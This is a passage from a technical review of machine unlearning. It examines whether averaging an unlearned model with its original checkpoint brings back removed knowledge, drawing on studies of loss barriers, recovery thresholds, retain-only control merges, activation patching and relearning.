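### Does distance predict a barrier?

The measured distances follow a similar pattern. Siddiqui and colleagues found that SCRUB, random relabelling and a method that scrambles internal activations moved the weights relatively little. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1 Sparse moved them further, and two of the team's proposed defences moved them furthest. One of those defences adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, which alone creates a distance of about 66 across 11 million weights. The noise per weight is also roughly a thousand times the typical change per weight in Chen and colleagues' Llama model, although weights in the two architectures aren't on the same scale.

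But two sets of weights can be close together and still have a large barrier between them. Another proposed defence trains the model to have a high loss at the midpoint between the old and new weights. It created a larger barrier than the other methods despite a fairly small distance. A loss surface can be steep in one direction and flat in another, so the loss can rise more over a short step than over a long one.

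Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance was the better of the two measures for predicting whether fine-tuning would restore knowledge. Chen and colleagues are more sceptical. They compared distance with how much knowledge returned after fine-tuning on forget and retain data, across 30 unlearned language models that still worked. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. It weakened to −0.10 when they left out their own pruning method.

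Both results concern relearning, which can follow a curved path through weight space. A merge with the old checkpoint is on the straight line between the two models, so the barrier along that line should be more informative about merging than the distance between them. Measuring the barrier requires evaluating a series of averages of the two models, but no training.

### From small classifiers to language models

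The ResNet-18 experiments tested whether the model recognized particular photographs, not whether it knew facts that can be expressed in many different words. ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, which rescales activations using averages and variances recorded during training. Siddiqui and colleagues averaged these statistics as well as the weights. A merge that averaged the weights but kept one parent's statistics might have done worse. Language models generally use normalization that calculates statistics afresh for each input, so they probably avoid this complication.

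The models' size may make connection more likely. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that unlearning changes each weight very little in a model with billions of them, and the distances Chen and colleagues measured on TOFU are consistent with this. But the change isn't always small. RMU moved Qwen2.5-14B by 26.3, far more than the smaller Llama models moved, though Qwen has only about ten times as many weights.

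Cheng and Amiri tested paths between pairs of language models that they had unlearned independently on TOFU. For gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, forget quality and model utility stayed almost constant along the path between the two models, even as the forget set grew. They did not for random labelling, which trains the model on deliberately wrong answers. For some methods, they found a curved connection but no straight one.

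Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, ran a related test on WMDP. They unlearned Zephyr-7B with the full forget set and, separately, with a random 1%, 5% or 10% of it, then averaged the resulting models in varying proportions. The unlearning score stayed roughly constant as the proportions varied, most clearly for the 5% and 10% subsets. That score is 100% minus accuracy on WMDP, so a model that guesses scores 75%. RMU with the full biosecurity forget set scored 69.5%, close to what a broken model would score by guessing. A flat unlearning curve is therefore little evidence that the averaged models are still useful. Cheng and Amiri's results are stronger evidence because they also tracked utility.

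These experiments suggest that models unlearned separately from the same parent often stay close enough to merge. Averaging two of them should then preserve the removal, because neither has the knowledge. The experiments don't establish that each unlearned model also connects to the parent, since two models can share a low-loss region that doesn't include the parent.

### When averaging with the base model fails

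Engineers average a fine-tuned model with its base to recover lost skills, but this doesn't always work. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested it on three models with about 7 billion weights, one trained extensively on code and two trained on worked reasoning. They merged each model with its earlier checkpoint and counted the questions the merged model started or stopped answering correctly, after correcting for lucky guesses.

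| Post-trained model | Effect of mixing in the earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Worse, even with a small share |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Much worse, even with a small share |
| OpenThinker-7B | Small overall gain, but moderate losses on some questions |

For the first two models, the averaged version lost abilities that the post-trained model had. Harmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happened because the weights had drifted further than is usual in merging research. They also note that they merged only two checkpoints at a time, while earlier studies often combined eight or more. They did not test either explanation by varying the drift or the number of models.

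A poor benchmark score after a merge also doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. In the same study, some coding models answered ordinary questions with code, or gave a number when the test required a letter. A merge could disrupt the format of a model's answers in this way while leaving its knowledge in place. If that knowledge includes material that unlearning was meant to remove, a low multiple-choice score could lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that the model lacks it.

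None of the three models had gone through unlearning, but the results still weaken the expectation that an accidental merge will look successful. If an engineer averages a heavily retrained model with an old checkpoint and the merged model's general abilities are worse, the engineer has an obvious reason to abandon the merge, whether or not the removed knowledge has returned.

### Removals followed by long further training

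After a removal, developers may keep training the model for months. If g is again the change from this further training, the current model differs from θ₀ by u + g. Since g may be much larger than u, evidence that θ₀ connects to the freshly unlearned model may no longer apply to the current one.

Long training doesn't always break the connection, though. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, trained RoBERTa, an early language model, on biomedical papers for another 12,500 steps, with 2,048 text samples per step. They then fine-tuned the original and updated models to identify relationships between chemicals and proteins, and tested 25 mixes of the two. Mixes near the midpoint performed only slightly worse than the two fine-tuned models, and more steps of biomedical training made little difference. When they replaced the updated model with a RoBERTa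 trained separately from scratch, performance dropped sharply near the midpoint.

They continued the training on product reviews, then computer science papers, then news. The dip was larger after the reviews than after the news, even though the model had trained for much longer by the end of the news. The kind of data evidently mattered more than the amount. They suggest that news is closest to RoBERTa's original training data, which may be why it did less damage.

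The RoBERTa results offer only limited reassurance about merging, because Qin and colleagues fine-tuned both endpoints on the same task before mixing them and measured only that task. A model could keep its score on chemical relationships while losing other abilities. Harmon and colleagues mixed the models without this fine-tuning and tested them on 12 varied benchmarks. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows how long a model can train before merging it with an old checkpoint will fail.

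Even if averaging fails, subtracting part of the removal vector u may still work. Suppose u has length 1 and the later training vector g has length 50, at right angles to u. Averaging the current model with θ₀ at w = 0.25 moves it about 12.5, mostly by discarding a quarter of the later training. Subtracting 0.25u moves it only 0.25. Both cancel a quarter of u, but the second step is one-fiftieth as long, so it is much less likely to run into a barrier.

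Such an old vector is less certain to have its original effect. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the original RoBERTa on a task and added the resulting weight change to versions that had trained further. With more training, the benefit shrank quickly at first and then levelled off, leaving performance well above that of the updated model without the added change. By analogy, a reversed removal vector might weaken as the model changes but still restore part of the knowledge. Long further training can make a plain average with the old checkpoint unusable, but it protects less well against someone who has both θ₀ and θᵤ and subtracts one from the other.

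## How small a share of the old checkpoint is enough?

The share needed depends on the unlearning method, how strongly the developer applied it, and what the evaluator measures, so no general figure exists. In one set of image models, a merge that is half old checkpoint would undo only about a third of the removal. In some language models, adding just enough of the old checkpoint to repair the unlearned model's ordinary skills brings back nearly everything that was removed.

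### Defining a recovery threshold

Let M(w) be the merged model's score on some measure of the forget set. The fraction of the loss that has returned at merge weight w is

R(w) = [M(w) − M(0)] / [M(1) − M(0)].

The recovery threshold is the smallest w at which R(w) reaches one half. One half is arbitrary, but using the same cutoff for every method makes their thresholds comparable.

The threshold depends on the measure, as the MUSE News scores for NPO with retain-set training show. Unlearning cut the verbatim score from 58.4 to 1.2, so half the loss is recovered when the merged model scores 29.8. The knowledge score fell only from 63.9 to 54.6, so its halfway point is about 59.3. A merged model may not reach both halfway points at the same w. The knowledge gap is only 9.3 points, so an error of a point or two in the score would shift the knowledge threshold considerably.

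Half the gap may also be the wrong standard for someone who wants the model to resemble one that never saw the data. The retain-only model scores 20.8 on verbatim text, so the NPO model could regain about a third of its loss and still reproduce no more than the retain-only model does. On knowledge, the NPO model scores far above the retain-only model's 33.1 even before any merge. The model trained with gradient ascent and retain-set training scores 31.0, just below the retain-only model, and would pass it after regaining 6% of its loss.

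Some measures, such as privacy leakage, are unsuitable for setting a threshold. Privacy leakage is 105.8 for the NPO model and −99.8 for the old checkpoint, so the halfway score is 3.0, which is almost ideal. A merged model could therefore get its best privacy score when half of the change has been reversed. The score can also be erratic. Cheng and Amiri saw it swing between +100 and −100 on a path between two models unlearned with RMU, while verbatim and knowledge scores barely changed.

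Forget quality has a different problem. It is a p-value, so the halfway point between two scores depends on the scale. If an unlearned model scores 0.8 and its old checkpoint scores 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, halfway is 0.4 on an ordinary scale but about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ on a logarithmic one. The usual cut-off of 0.05 avoids the choice of scale, but a model passes it more easily when the forget set is small. For the p-value to drop below 0.05, the two cumulative distributions must differ at their widest point by about 0.30 on TOFU's two-author set, but only about 0.10 on the 20-author set.

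### Why recovery is rarely proportional to w

A second-order expansion of the forget-set loss L around the old checkpoint gives a first estimate of the curve. The merged model is θ₀ + (1 − w)u, so

L(θ₀ + (1 − w)u) ≈ L(θ₀) + (1 − w)∇L·u + ½(1 − w)² uᵀHu,

where ∇L is the slope of the loss at θ₀ and H, the Hessian, describes its curvature there. Training has already lowered the loss on this data, so the slope at θ₀ should be close to zero. That leaves the last term, and the loss added by unlearning shrinks in proportion to (1 − w)². Half of it has gone when (1 − w)² = ½, which gives a threshold of w ≈ 0.29.

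The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and unlearning can raise the loss far beyond that range. The model's answers also don't change in step with the loss. Once a correct answer is very unlikely, lowering its probability further has no visible effect on what the model answers, and neither does reversing the last part of that drop.

In the earlier toy model, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose unlearning lowers the internal score s from 4 to −9, and merging raises s linearly with w. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve. The table compares the fraction recovered on that curve with the fractions given by a straight line and by the quadratic estimate.

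| Merge weight w | Straight line | Quadratic loss | S-shaped probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 44% | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 8% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 94% | 69% |
| Recovery threshold | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The choice of measure alone can produce much of this difference. Measuring the S-shaped model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) instead of the probability lowers the threshold from 0.69 to 0.35, even though the weights are the same.

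When the old checkpoint's share of the merge is very small, its effect depends mostly on how steeply the loss on the forgotten data was rising when unlearning stopped. If it was still rising steeply, even a 1% share lowers the loss noticeably, but if it had levelled off, the first few percent do almost nothing. Gradient ascent often stops while the loss is still rising steeply, because that loss has no upper limit. However, the model may already be producing gibberish by then, so the loss can fall a long way before any correct answer reappears.

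### A sweep from the original model to the unlearned one

Cheng and Amiri measured this path in language models on TOFU and MUSE. They tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, its variant SimNPO, and RMU. They normally evaluated 16 equally spaced mixes, about 0.067 apart. On TOFU they tracked forget quality, model utility and the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. On MUSE they tracked verbatim memory, knowledge of the forget and retain sets, and privacy leakage.

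They label positions with t, from 0 at the original model to 1 at the unlearned one, so w = 1 − t. A mix at t = 0.8 contains 20% of the old checkpoint. They published the sweep as plotted curves with a written description but no table of values, so it is better evidence about the shape of the path than about any exact threshold.

The retain and forget scores changed very differently along the path, and forgetting appeared only after the weights had moved a certain distance from the original. The quadratic estimate predicts a similar slow start, since the loss rises by only a quarter of its total increase in the first half of the path to the unlearned model.

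The share of the old checkpoint needed to undo the removal depends on where forgetting begins and ends, so a small share will not always be enough. Suppose one method does all its forgetting between t = 0.80 and t = 0.95. A merge starts to restore knowledge at w = 0.05 and has restored all of it by w = 0.20, so this removal is fragile. If another method does its forgetting between t = 0.30 and t = 0.45, nothing returns until w = 0.55, and the removal would survive a merge with equal shares of the two checkpoints almost intact.

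Cheng and Amiri's finding is a reason to test small merge weights for each method. It doesn't establish that small weights are enough, because Cheng and Amiri do not say that strong forgetting always lies near the unlearned end.

### Which abilities return first?

On MUSE, verbatim memory faded before knowledge. Cheng and Amiri saw a similar pattern on TOFU, where the overlap with correct answers fell earlier and more smoothly than forget quality improved. They interpret both results as signs that a model stops reproducing the text before it loses the underlying knowledge.

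The MUSE result is the more convincing of the two because both of its scores measure overlap with a reference text. Forget quality can stay near zero until the model's truth ratios closely match the retain-only model's, so it would tend to improve late whatever the model had lost. Even on MUSE, the order may partly reflect task difficulty, since one wrong word can throw off the rest of a long quotation but leave a short factual answer correct.

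The claim that knowledge returns before verbatim text during a merge is an inference, because Cheng and Amiri describe the path only in the direction of forgetting. For example, if verbatim text faded between t = 0.3 and t = 0.5, and knowledge faded between t = 0.6 and t = 0.9, knowledge would return between w = 0.1 and w = 0.4 and verbatim text between w = 0.5 and w = 0.7. A merge at w = 0.4 would then restore all of the knowledge but none of the verbatim text.

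### Merging until the model is useful again

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, merged unlearned models with their originals to compare unlearning methods fairly, which is difficult when one method removes more and another does less damage. They mixed in the original model until each unlearned model had recovered most of its performance on retained data, then compared how much of the material it was meant to forget each one could reproduce.

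An engineer who merges to repair a damaged model would choose w in much the same way. Wang and colleagues suggest mixing as a practical technique and note that it can preserve overall performance after plain gradient ascent.

They measured memory with extraction strength, which is 1 minus the smallest fraction of an answer that the model must be given to complete the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its score is 0.75. They compared five measures under jailbreak prompts, probes of the model's internal layers, relearning and random changes to the text, and chose extraction strength because it gave the most consistent results overall. ROUGE, the overlap measure used for both MUSE memory scores, was among the least reliable.

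In Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft language model, extraction strength changed smoothly and mostly in one direction as the mixing proportion increased. This is compatible with the threshold Cheng and Amiri describe, since an S-shaped curve is also smooth.

The next table shows the share of the lost extraction strength that returned once the model had regained roughly 90% (Llama) or 95% (Phi) of its original performance on retained questions. The shares are calculated from the scores Wang and colleagues report before and after mixing. KL is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on retained data.

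| Method | Llama, 2 authors | Llama, 10 authors | Llama, 20 authors | Phi, 2 authors | Phi, 10 authors | Phi, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 17% | 91% | 59% | 63% | 53% | 47% |
| KL | 6% | 12% | 31% | 35% | 67% | 93% |
| NPO | 20% | 3% | 31% | 11% | 61% | 56% |
| RMU | 63% | 52% | 91% | 78% | 76% | 98% |

In 14 of the 24 cases, including every RMU case, repairing the model brought back at least half of what unlearning had removed. But before repair, the RMU models also scored zero on retained questions, so these settings were far more destructive than those used for the RMU model that barely lost accuracy on MMLU. The RMU results here may not apply to gentler settings.

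The ten-author results for Llama show how much the amount of damage matters. Gradient ascent had reduced performance on retained questions to zero, so the repair had to undo most of the unlearning. The NPO model still had 60% of its original performance on these questions, and mixing raised that to 87% while bringing back only 3% of the lost extraction strength. The gradient ascent model regained 94% of its performance on these questions, which slightly favours NPO in the comparison but is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

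Recovery thresholds can't be calculated from the comparison, because it lists the models' scores but not their mixing proportions. A 91% recovery could mean that the knowledge returned at a small w or that the model needed a large w to work again. The difference hardly matters to an engineer who only wants a working model.

The setting that controls how strongly gradient difference protects retained data can change the outcome as much as the choice of method. On the ten-author task, Llama's extraction strength after mixing was 0.09 with this setting at 4 and 0.74 at 100, compared with 0.77 before unlearning. Unlearning may have removed less to begin with under the stronger protection. Either way, a threshold measured for one gradient difference model is weak evidence about the threshold for another.

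Wang and colleagues also tested paraphrased answers. In the ten-author NPO case for Llama, 60% of the lost extraction strength returned for paraphrases, compared with 3% for the original wording. The share was higher for paraphrases in 18 of the 24 cases. This is weak evidence that knowledge returns before exact text, because the model must still reproduce the paraphrase word for word and the two scores may come from different mixes.

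### When half the old checkpoint is not enough

Merging with θ₀ weakens a subtracted task vector just as a smaller scaling factor would, so any experiment that varies the strength of the subtraction also shows the effect of merging. An equal merge halves the strength.

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports such figures for image models, using vectors calculated in one model and subtracted from another. Averaged over 240 combinations, subtraction lowered accuracy on the removed task by 35.22 percentage points at full strength and 23.04 at half strength. An equal merge of the full-strength model with its original would therefore undo only 35% of the removal, so the average recovery threshold is above 0.5.

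The same merge would repair about three quarters of the unintended damage to other abilities, while undoing about a third of the removal. The loss on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs used as a control, would shrink from 4.55 points to 1.00, and the loss on ImageNet from 6.66 to 1.73.

This pattern is even stronger after excessive unlearning. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* raised the unlearning strength from 2 to 4 over a slightly smaller set of combinations. An equal merge with the old checkpoint would reverse that increase. Accuracy would rise from 7.3% to 15.4% on the removed task, from 34.2% to 58.9% on CIFAR-100, and from 21.6% to 47.0% on ImageNet. A developer who has unlearned too aggressively could therefore merge in some of the old checkpoint and keep most of the removal.

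Ilharco and colleagues saw the same asymmetry when they varied the strength of subtraction in image models. At low strengths, accuracy fell faster on the target task than on the control task. A merge that partly reverses the subtraction should therefore repair much of the control task before it restores the target.

*CATA* (2026) removes data from image models in several steps. Accuracy on the removed data also fell as the unlearning strength increased, while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable across a wide range of strengths. The method uses a strength of 0.7. An equal merge with the old checkpoint would halve this to 0.35, where forgetting is weaker.

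These results are evidence against assuming that a small w is always enough. However, they come from image classification and from subtraction, and the trade-off can be much less favourable in repaired language models. In Llama with ten authors, restoring the retained performance that gradient ascent had damaged brought back nearly all of the removed text.

### An unlearned model that no mixture improved

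In *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, Shi and Wang (2026) trained PreResNet-110, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and unlearned a random 10% of the training pictures in three ways: further training on the retained pictures, random relabelling, and gradient ascent. They tested straight-line mixes of the original with each unlearned model. The best model was always the unlearned one, with none of the original mixed in. This result might seem to show that merging doesn't restore knowledge.

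"Best" here means closest to a model retrained without the pictures. By this measure, mixing did not improve the unlearning, but it may still have brought back some of the removed information.

Shi and Wang attribute the result to loss barriers between the models, but the starting scores may explain it more simply. The retrained model classified 89.5% of the removed pictures correctly, whereas the three unlearned models scored 99.6%, 95.9% and 99.9% in the order above. None had forgotten enough, so any step back towards the original would normally move their scores further from the retrained model's. There was also very little left to recover. If the original scored close to 100%, the recovery threshold for gradient ascent would be based on a gap of about a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to measure reliably.

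They did find better models on a curved path. Each point on it mixes the original model, the unlearned model and a third set of weights, which they train to raise the loss on the removed pictures while keeping it low on the others. The best points lay between t = 0.75 and t = 1. At t = 0.75, the mix is 6.25% original model, 37.5% trained weights and 56.25% unlearned model. Across seven unlearning methods, this roughly halved the average difference from retraining. A mix can contain some of the old checkpoint and still forget more than the unlearned model did, but this takes further training, which an ordinary merge doesn't include.

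### How many merge weights to test

A coarse set of tests can miss the threshold. An evaluator who tests 16 equally spaced values of w can locate it only to within about 0.067. If most of the knowledge has already returned at the first mix, the evaluator knows only that the threshold is below 0.067. Testing only an equal merge is worse. In the S-shaped example, that test would show a reassuring 8% recovery, although a merge at w = 0.75 would restore 69%.

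Repeated halving needs fewer tests. Wang and colleagues use it to find the right mix for each model. They test the midpoint, decide which half of the range contains the answer, and repeat. Six tests narrow a range of width 1 to a width of about 0.016. The method assumes that the score moves in one direction as w increases. If recovery rises, dips and rises again, halving may find the later crossing and miss the smaller w that matters. A rough sweep with extra points near w = 0, followed by halving around the first crossing, reduces that risk.

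An average score also hides differences between individual facts. Shi and Wang start from an earlier finding that different examples are best forgotten at different points in training, so no single stopping point suits them all. Different facts probably also return at different merge weights. Suppose a model has forgotten 20 authors, and each author's details return at a different merge weight, spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The recovery threshold for the whole set is about 0.5, but the first author's details return at 0.1. If that author had asked for the deletion, a merge well below the threshold for the set would undo it.

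## Does recovery by merging prove that the knowledge was never removed?

Recovery by merging does not prove that the knowledge was never removed. The old checkpoint contains the knowledge, so a merge can bring it back even if the unlearned model retains none of it. At w = 1 the merged model is the old checkpoint, so recovery is certain however well the unlearning worked. Recovery is evidence about the unlearned model only if the merge brings back more knowledge than the old checkpoint, the donor, would supply by itself.

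Whether the recovered knowledge came from θᵤ or θ₀ matters for judging the unlearning method, though it makes no difference to a person whose data reappears in the merged model. If θᵤ still contains traces of the knowledge, prompts or further training might also recover it without the old checkpoint. If all of the knowledge came from θ₀, keeping θ₀ private should prevent recovery.

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case, in which the model without the removed text had never been trained on it. They fine-tuned the same pretrained models with and without a forget set. Someone with access to both versions could still recover more of the forget set than from the version trained on it alone. The retain-only model helped only because its differences from the other version pointed to what was missing. Wu and colleagues compared the models' outputs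 and did not merge their weights, but recovery by merging also doesn't prove by itself that the unlearned model kept the knowledge.

### A control merge

An evaluator can separate the two sources by merging the same old checkpoint, at the same w, with a retain-only model θᵣ trained from the same base. If this merge regains as much knowledge as the merge with θᵤ, all of that knowledge could have come from the old checkpoint. If the merge with θᵤ regains more, some of it may have come from θᵤ. Siddiqui and colleagues set a similar standard for relearning, under which an unlearned model should do no better on the removed data than a retrained one after both receive the same fine-tuning.

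The algebra shows what the control is looking for. Let θₚ again be the checkpoint from before the data, and suppose that training added r from the retain set and k from the forget set. Then θ₀ = θₚ + r + k and θᵣ = θₚ + r, and the merges are

- with the retain-only model: θₚ + r + wk
- with the unlearned model: θₚ + r + k + (1 − w)u

If unlearning subtracted exactly what the forget set had added, then u = −k and the two merges are identical. If it instead left k in place and added a change that stops the model from using it, the merge contains k at full strength and a weakened form of that change. Tang and colleagues cautioned that real training doesn't divide so neatly into r and k, but the contrast still holds.

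### When the control is inconclusive

The two merges may behave alike despite this difference in the weights. Suppose that recalling a fact uses two weights, one for storage and one for retrieval, and that the strength of recall is their product. Both weights are 1 in the old checkpoint.

| Model merged with the old checkpoint | Storage, retrieval | Recall at w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
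|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned, with retrieval blocked | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Retain-only, with neither part | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Retain-only, with retrieval learned from other facts | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The unlearned model still stores the fact. Comparing it with a merged retain-only model reveals this only if the retain-only model lacks both the fact and the ability to retrieve it. If the retain-only model has learned to retrieve similar facts, merging it recovers just as much. Equal recovery is therefore weak evidence that unlearning removed the fact.

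An unlearned model can also regain less than the control even if none of its knowledge was removed. In the earlier toy model, the old checkpoint's internal score for the right answer is 4. Suppose the retain-only model scores −4 and a heavily suppressed model scores −9. Both almost never answer correctly, so an accuracy test can't distinguish them. After an equal merge with the old checkpoint, the retain-only model has a 50% probability of giving the right answer and the suppressed model has 8%. Evaluators should therefore compare models that start with the same probability of the right answer, because this probability can differ between models with the same accuracy.

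A control retrained from scratch creates another problem. Because of the loss barrier that Siddiqui and colleagues found, it would perform badly once merged with the old checkpoint, and any recovery by the unlearned model would look like proof of surviving traces by comparison. The test is fair only if both merged models still perform well on the retain set.

The retain-only models in benchmarks such as TOFU mostly avoid this because they share the old checkpoint's pretraining. No such control exists for the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests, which models acquire during pretraining. To make one, a developer would have to repeat the pretraining without that material, and the resulting model might not merge with the old checkpoint.

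### The same control inside the network

The donor problem also arises when researchers copy activations from one model into another. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) run a forget-set question and its answer through the old model, but replace the old model's activations at one layer with those of the unlearned model. They then measure how far the log-probability of the answer's key words falls. A small fall suggests that the unlearned model's activations still carry the knowledge, but the old model also contains that knowledge and might reconstruct the answer in its later layers.

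To handle this, they first make the same replacement with a retain-only model. The fall it causes shows how much the old model depends on forget-set knowledge at that layer. They divide the unlearned model's fall by this baseline and limit the ratio to between 0 and 1. They then average the ratios over all layers with a baseline above 0.05, weighting each layer by its baseline. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means the model has lost as much as if it had never seen the data. Suppose the baselines at two layers are 2.0 and 1.0, and the unlearned model's falls are 0.5 and 0.8. The ratios are 0.25 and 0.8, and the weighted average is 1.3/3, or 0.43.

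In tests on models with known training data, the score was close to the fraction of the forget set left out of training. Llama models with 1 billion weights trained without 10% or 50% of the forget set scored 0.15 and 0.50, and models with 8 billion weights scored 0.10 and 0.46. In a comparison of 30 models trained on the forget set with 30 trained without it, the score correctly ranked a random pair, one from each group, 97% of the time, compared with 95% for the truth ratio and 72% for ROUGE.

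Lee, Kim and Jo's design supports using a retain-only baseline for merges, although they did not merge weights. The design has a similar weakness, however. A method such as RMU scrambles activations, which could lower the old model's predictions as much as activations that never carried the knowledge would. The score would then be high at those layers even if other weights still stored the facts.

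### Restoring a model part by part

An older experiment is often taken as evidence that unlearning leaves knowledge in place. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, including Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They used gradient difference and direct preference optimization, the paired-answer method that NPO adapts. Then they restored parts of the original model to see which ones brought the answers back.

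They focused on attention, which moves information between words, and on the feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which researchers often treat as a store of facts. Each MLP contains many value vectors, computes a coefficient for each one, and outputs the sum of the vectors weighted by those coefficients.

To score recovery, they measured the squared difference between a model's next-token scores and the original model's, averaged over 30 generated tokens on questions about the concept. Recovery is the fraction of this difference that restoration removes, so reducing the difference from 10 to 2 gives a recovery of 0.8. They generally restored five consecutive layers at a time.

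| Part restored | What came from the original model | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Weights | Below 0.001 at every layer |
| Attention, from the middle layers on | Activations | Above 0.3 |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | Activations | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention together | Activations | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Restoring attention also changes the coefficients in later layers. When Hong and colleagues prevented this, restoring attention alone recovered only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo, while restoring the last layers' coefficients still recovered 0.8 or more.

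Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning barely changes the knowledge in the value vectors and instead changes how the model retrieves it. The value-vector result shows that changes to those weights did not cause the forgetting, at least when tested five layers at a time. It is less clear whether the facts survived, because the high scores come from activations computed by the original model, which could still produce the answers. That model may have already computed an answer by the last layers, and the coefficients would carry the answer into the unlearned model. A retain-only model might recover as much if it received the same activations, but Hong and colleagues had no such control. Training one would have been very expensive because the concepts came from pretraining.

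They also found that, as unlearning continued, the models' answers to unrelated questions drifted from the originals along with their answers about the target concepts. Damage to a shared retrieval process would cause this drift, but the drift doesn't show that the target facts survived.

The results suggest that a merge restoring only the value vectors would recover little knowledge. A merge with θ₀ also partly restores the weights that compute attention and coefficients, so it can repair retrieval. It is still unknown how much of the recovered knowledge was already in θᵤ.

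### Recovery without a donor

Tests that don't use the old checkpoint's weights are better than merging at finding traces of removed knowledge. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on retained pictures alone restored performance on the removed pictures in the SCRUB model and many other unlearned models. The model retrained from scratch did not improve on the removed pictures, so the retained pictures could not have supplied the missing information, and the unlearned models must have kept it. Retraining from scratch doesn't undermine this control, because the test involves no merge.

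The difference appeared only with atypical pictures, not with ones a classifier could recognize anyway. A language model can likewise infer some facts it never learned directly, so an evaluator should choose facts the retain-only model cannot guess.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how such recovery happens in two-layer networks trained to recognize when a logical formula is true. A formula might be true if variables 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all on, or if 5, 6, 7 and 8 are. Each group of variables, or clause, stands for one piece of knowledge, and its pattern is visible in the first layer's weights.

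They removed a clause by gradient ascent, task vector subtraction, or distillation. Distillation here meant training a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on the other clauses. They then trained the resulting networks only on those other clauses. The table shows how often a network came to recognize at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied the removed clause.

| Removal method | Clauses with separate variables | Clauses that share variables |
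|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46% | 83% |
| Task vector | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0% | 6% |

The removed clause often returned after gradient ascent or task-vector subtraction, although the training data contained no examples of it. Those methods had barely changed the direction of the relevant weights, whereas the distilled networks used entirely different weights.

Next, Kodama and colleagues compared the weight change during recovery with the change that would exactly undo the removal. For each neuron and clause, they calculated the fraction of the recovery that lay along that line. This fraction averaged between 0.96 and 1.00 for task-vector removal followed by unrelated training. Random movement would average about 0.42 for a clause of four variables and 0.29 for one of eight. Training on unrelated material therefore seems to have moved the weights back along the removal vector,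 as a merge with θ₀ does.

Some of this alignment may be an artefact of the formulas. The variables in a clause are interchangeable, so removal and retraining might each change all their weights by similar amounts, which would align the two changes anyway. The fraction is also the same whether the weights move towards the original or away from it, but the return of the clause suggests that they moved towards it.

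The distilled networks are also an imperfect control. Within the same training budget, they failed to recover the clause even when the data included it alongside the other clauses, though they relearned it when trained on it alone. Their failure after unrelated training may therefore be partly due to slow learning, not just the absence of traces.

Researchers can also use prompts to test whether knowledge remains. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that changing an unlearned model's weights produces a new model, so it changes only the prompt. Emphasizing selected key words recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as random sampling did. Prompting avoids the main problem with merging, which is that the donor's weights may supply the knowledge, but a prompt can also hint at the answer. A retain-only model should therefore receive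 the same prompts, and only what the unlearned model recovers beyond that baseline should count.

### How much can a donor supply by itself?

If averaging destroys knowledge that only one model has, a strong recovery is more likely to involve traces of the knowledge left in θᵤ. *Fuse to Forget* offers some evidence that averaging does this. It averaged six language models, each trained to rely on a different shortcut, and the merged model almost completely lost all six shortcuts while improving slightly on the main task. The shortcuts depended on different weights in each model, while the models used similar weights for the knowledge they shared.

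Memorized text lasted longer. The same study fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on news articles, giving some articles to all three copies and others to only one. It scored memorization on a scale where the original GPT-2 is 1 and lower values mean stronger memory. On articles that only one copy had seen, that copy scored 0.22, the others scored about 1.5, and the average of the three models scored 0.66. One model with a third of the weight moved the score about two thirds of the way from the others' level to its own. The averaged model scored 0.24 on articles that all three had seen, so memorization was stronger when the copies shared it, but a single donor could clearly supply much of it alone.

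*Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* allows a closer comparison. It added small patches to photographs, whose pattern revealed each picture's class. One model learned to use coloured patches and another to use patches of grey noise. In the parallel set-up, both models started from the same pretrained classifier. In the sequential set-up, the noise model started from the finished colour model and lost most of its ability to use the coloured patches as it trained.

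This lets us compare a model that once had a skill with one that never did. The table shows the fraction of the accuracy gap that closed when the skilled model made up 30% or 70% of the merge. We calculated these fractions from the published accuracies.

| Skill | What the other model had learned | Recovered at 30% share | Recovered at 70% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, parallel | Never had the skill | 6% | 50% |
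| Colour, sequential | Had it and mostly lost it | 18% | 77% |
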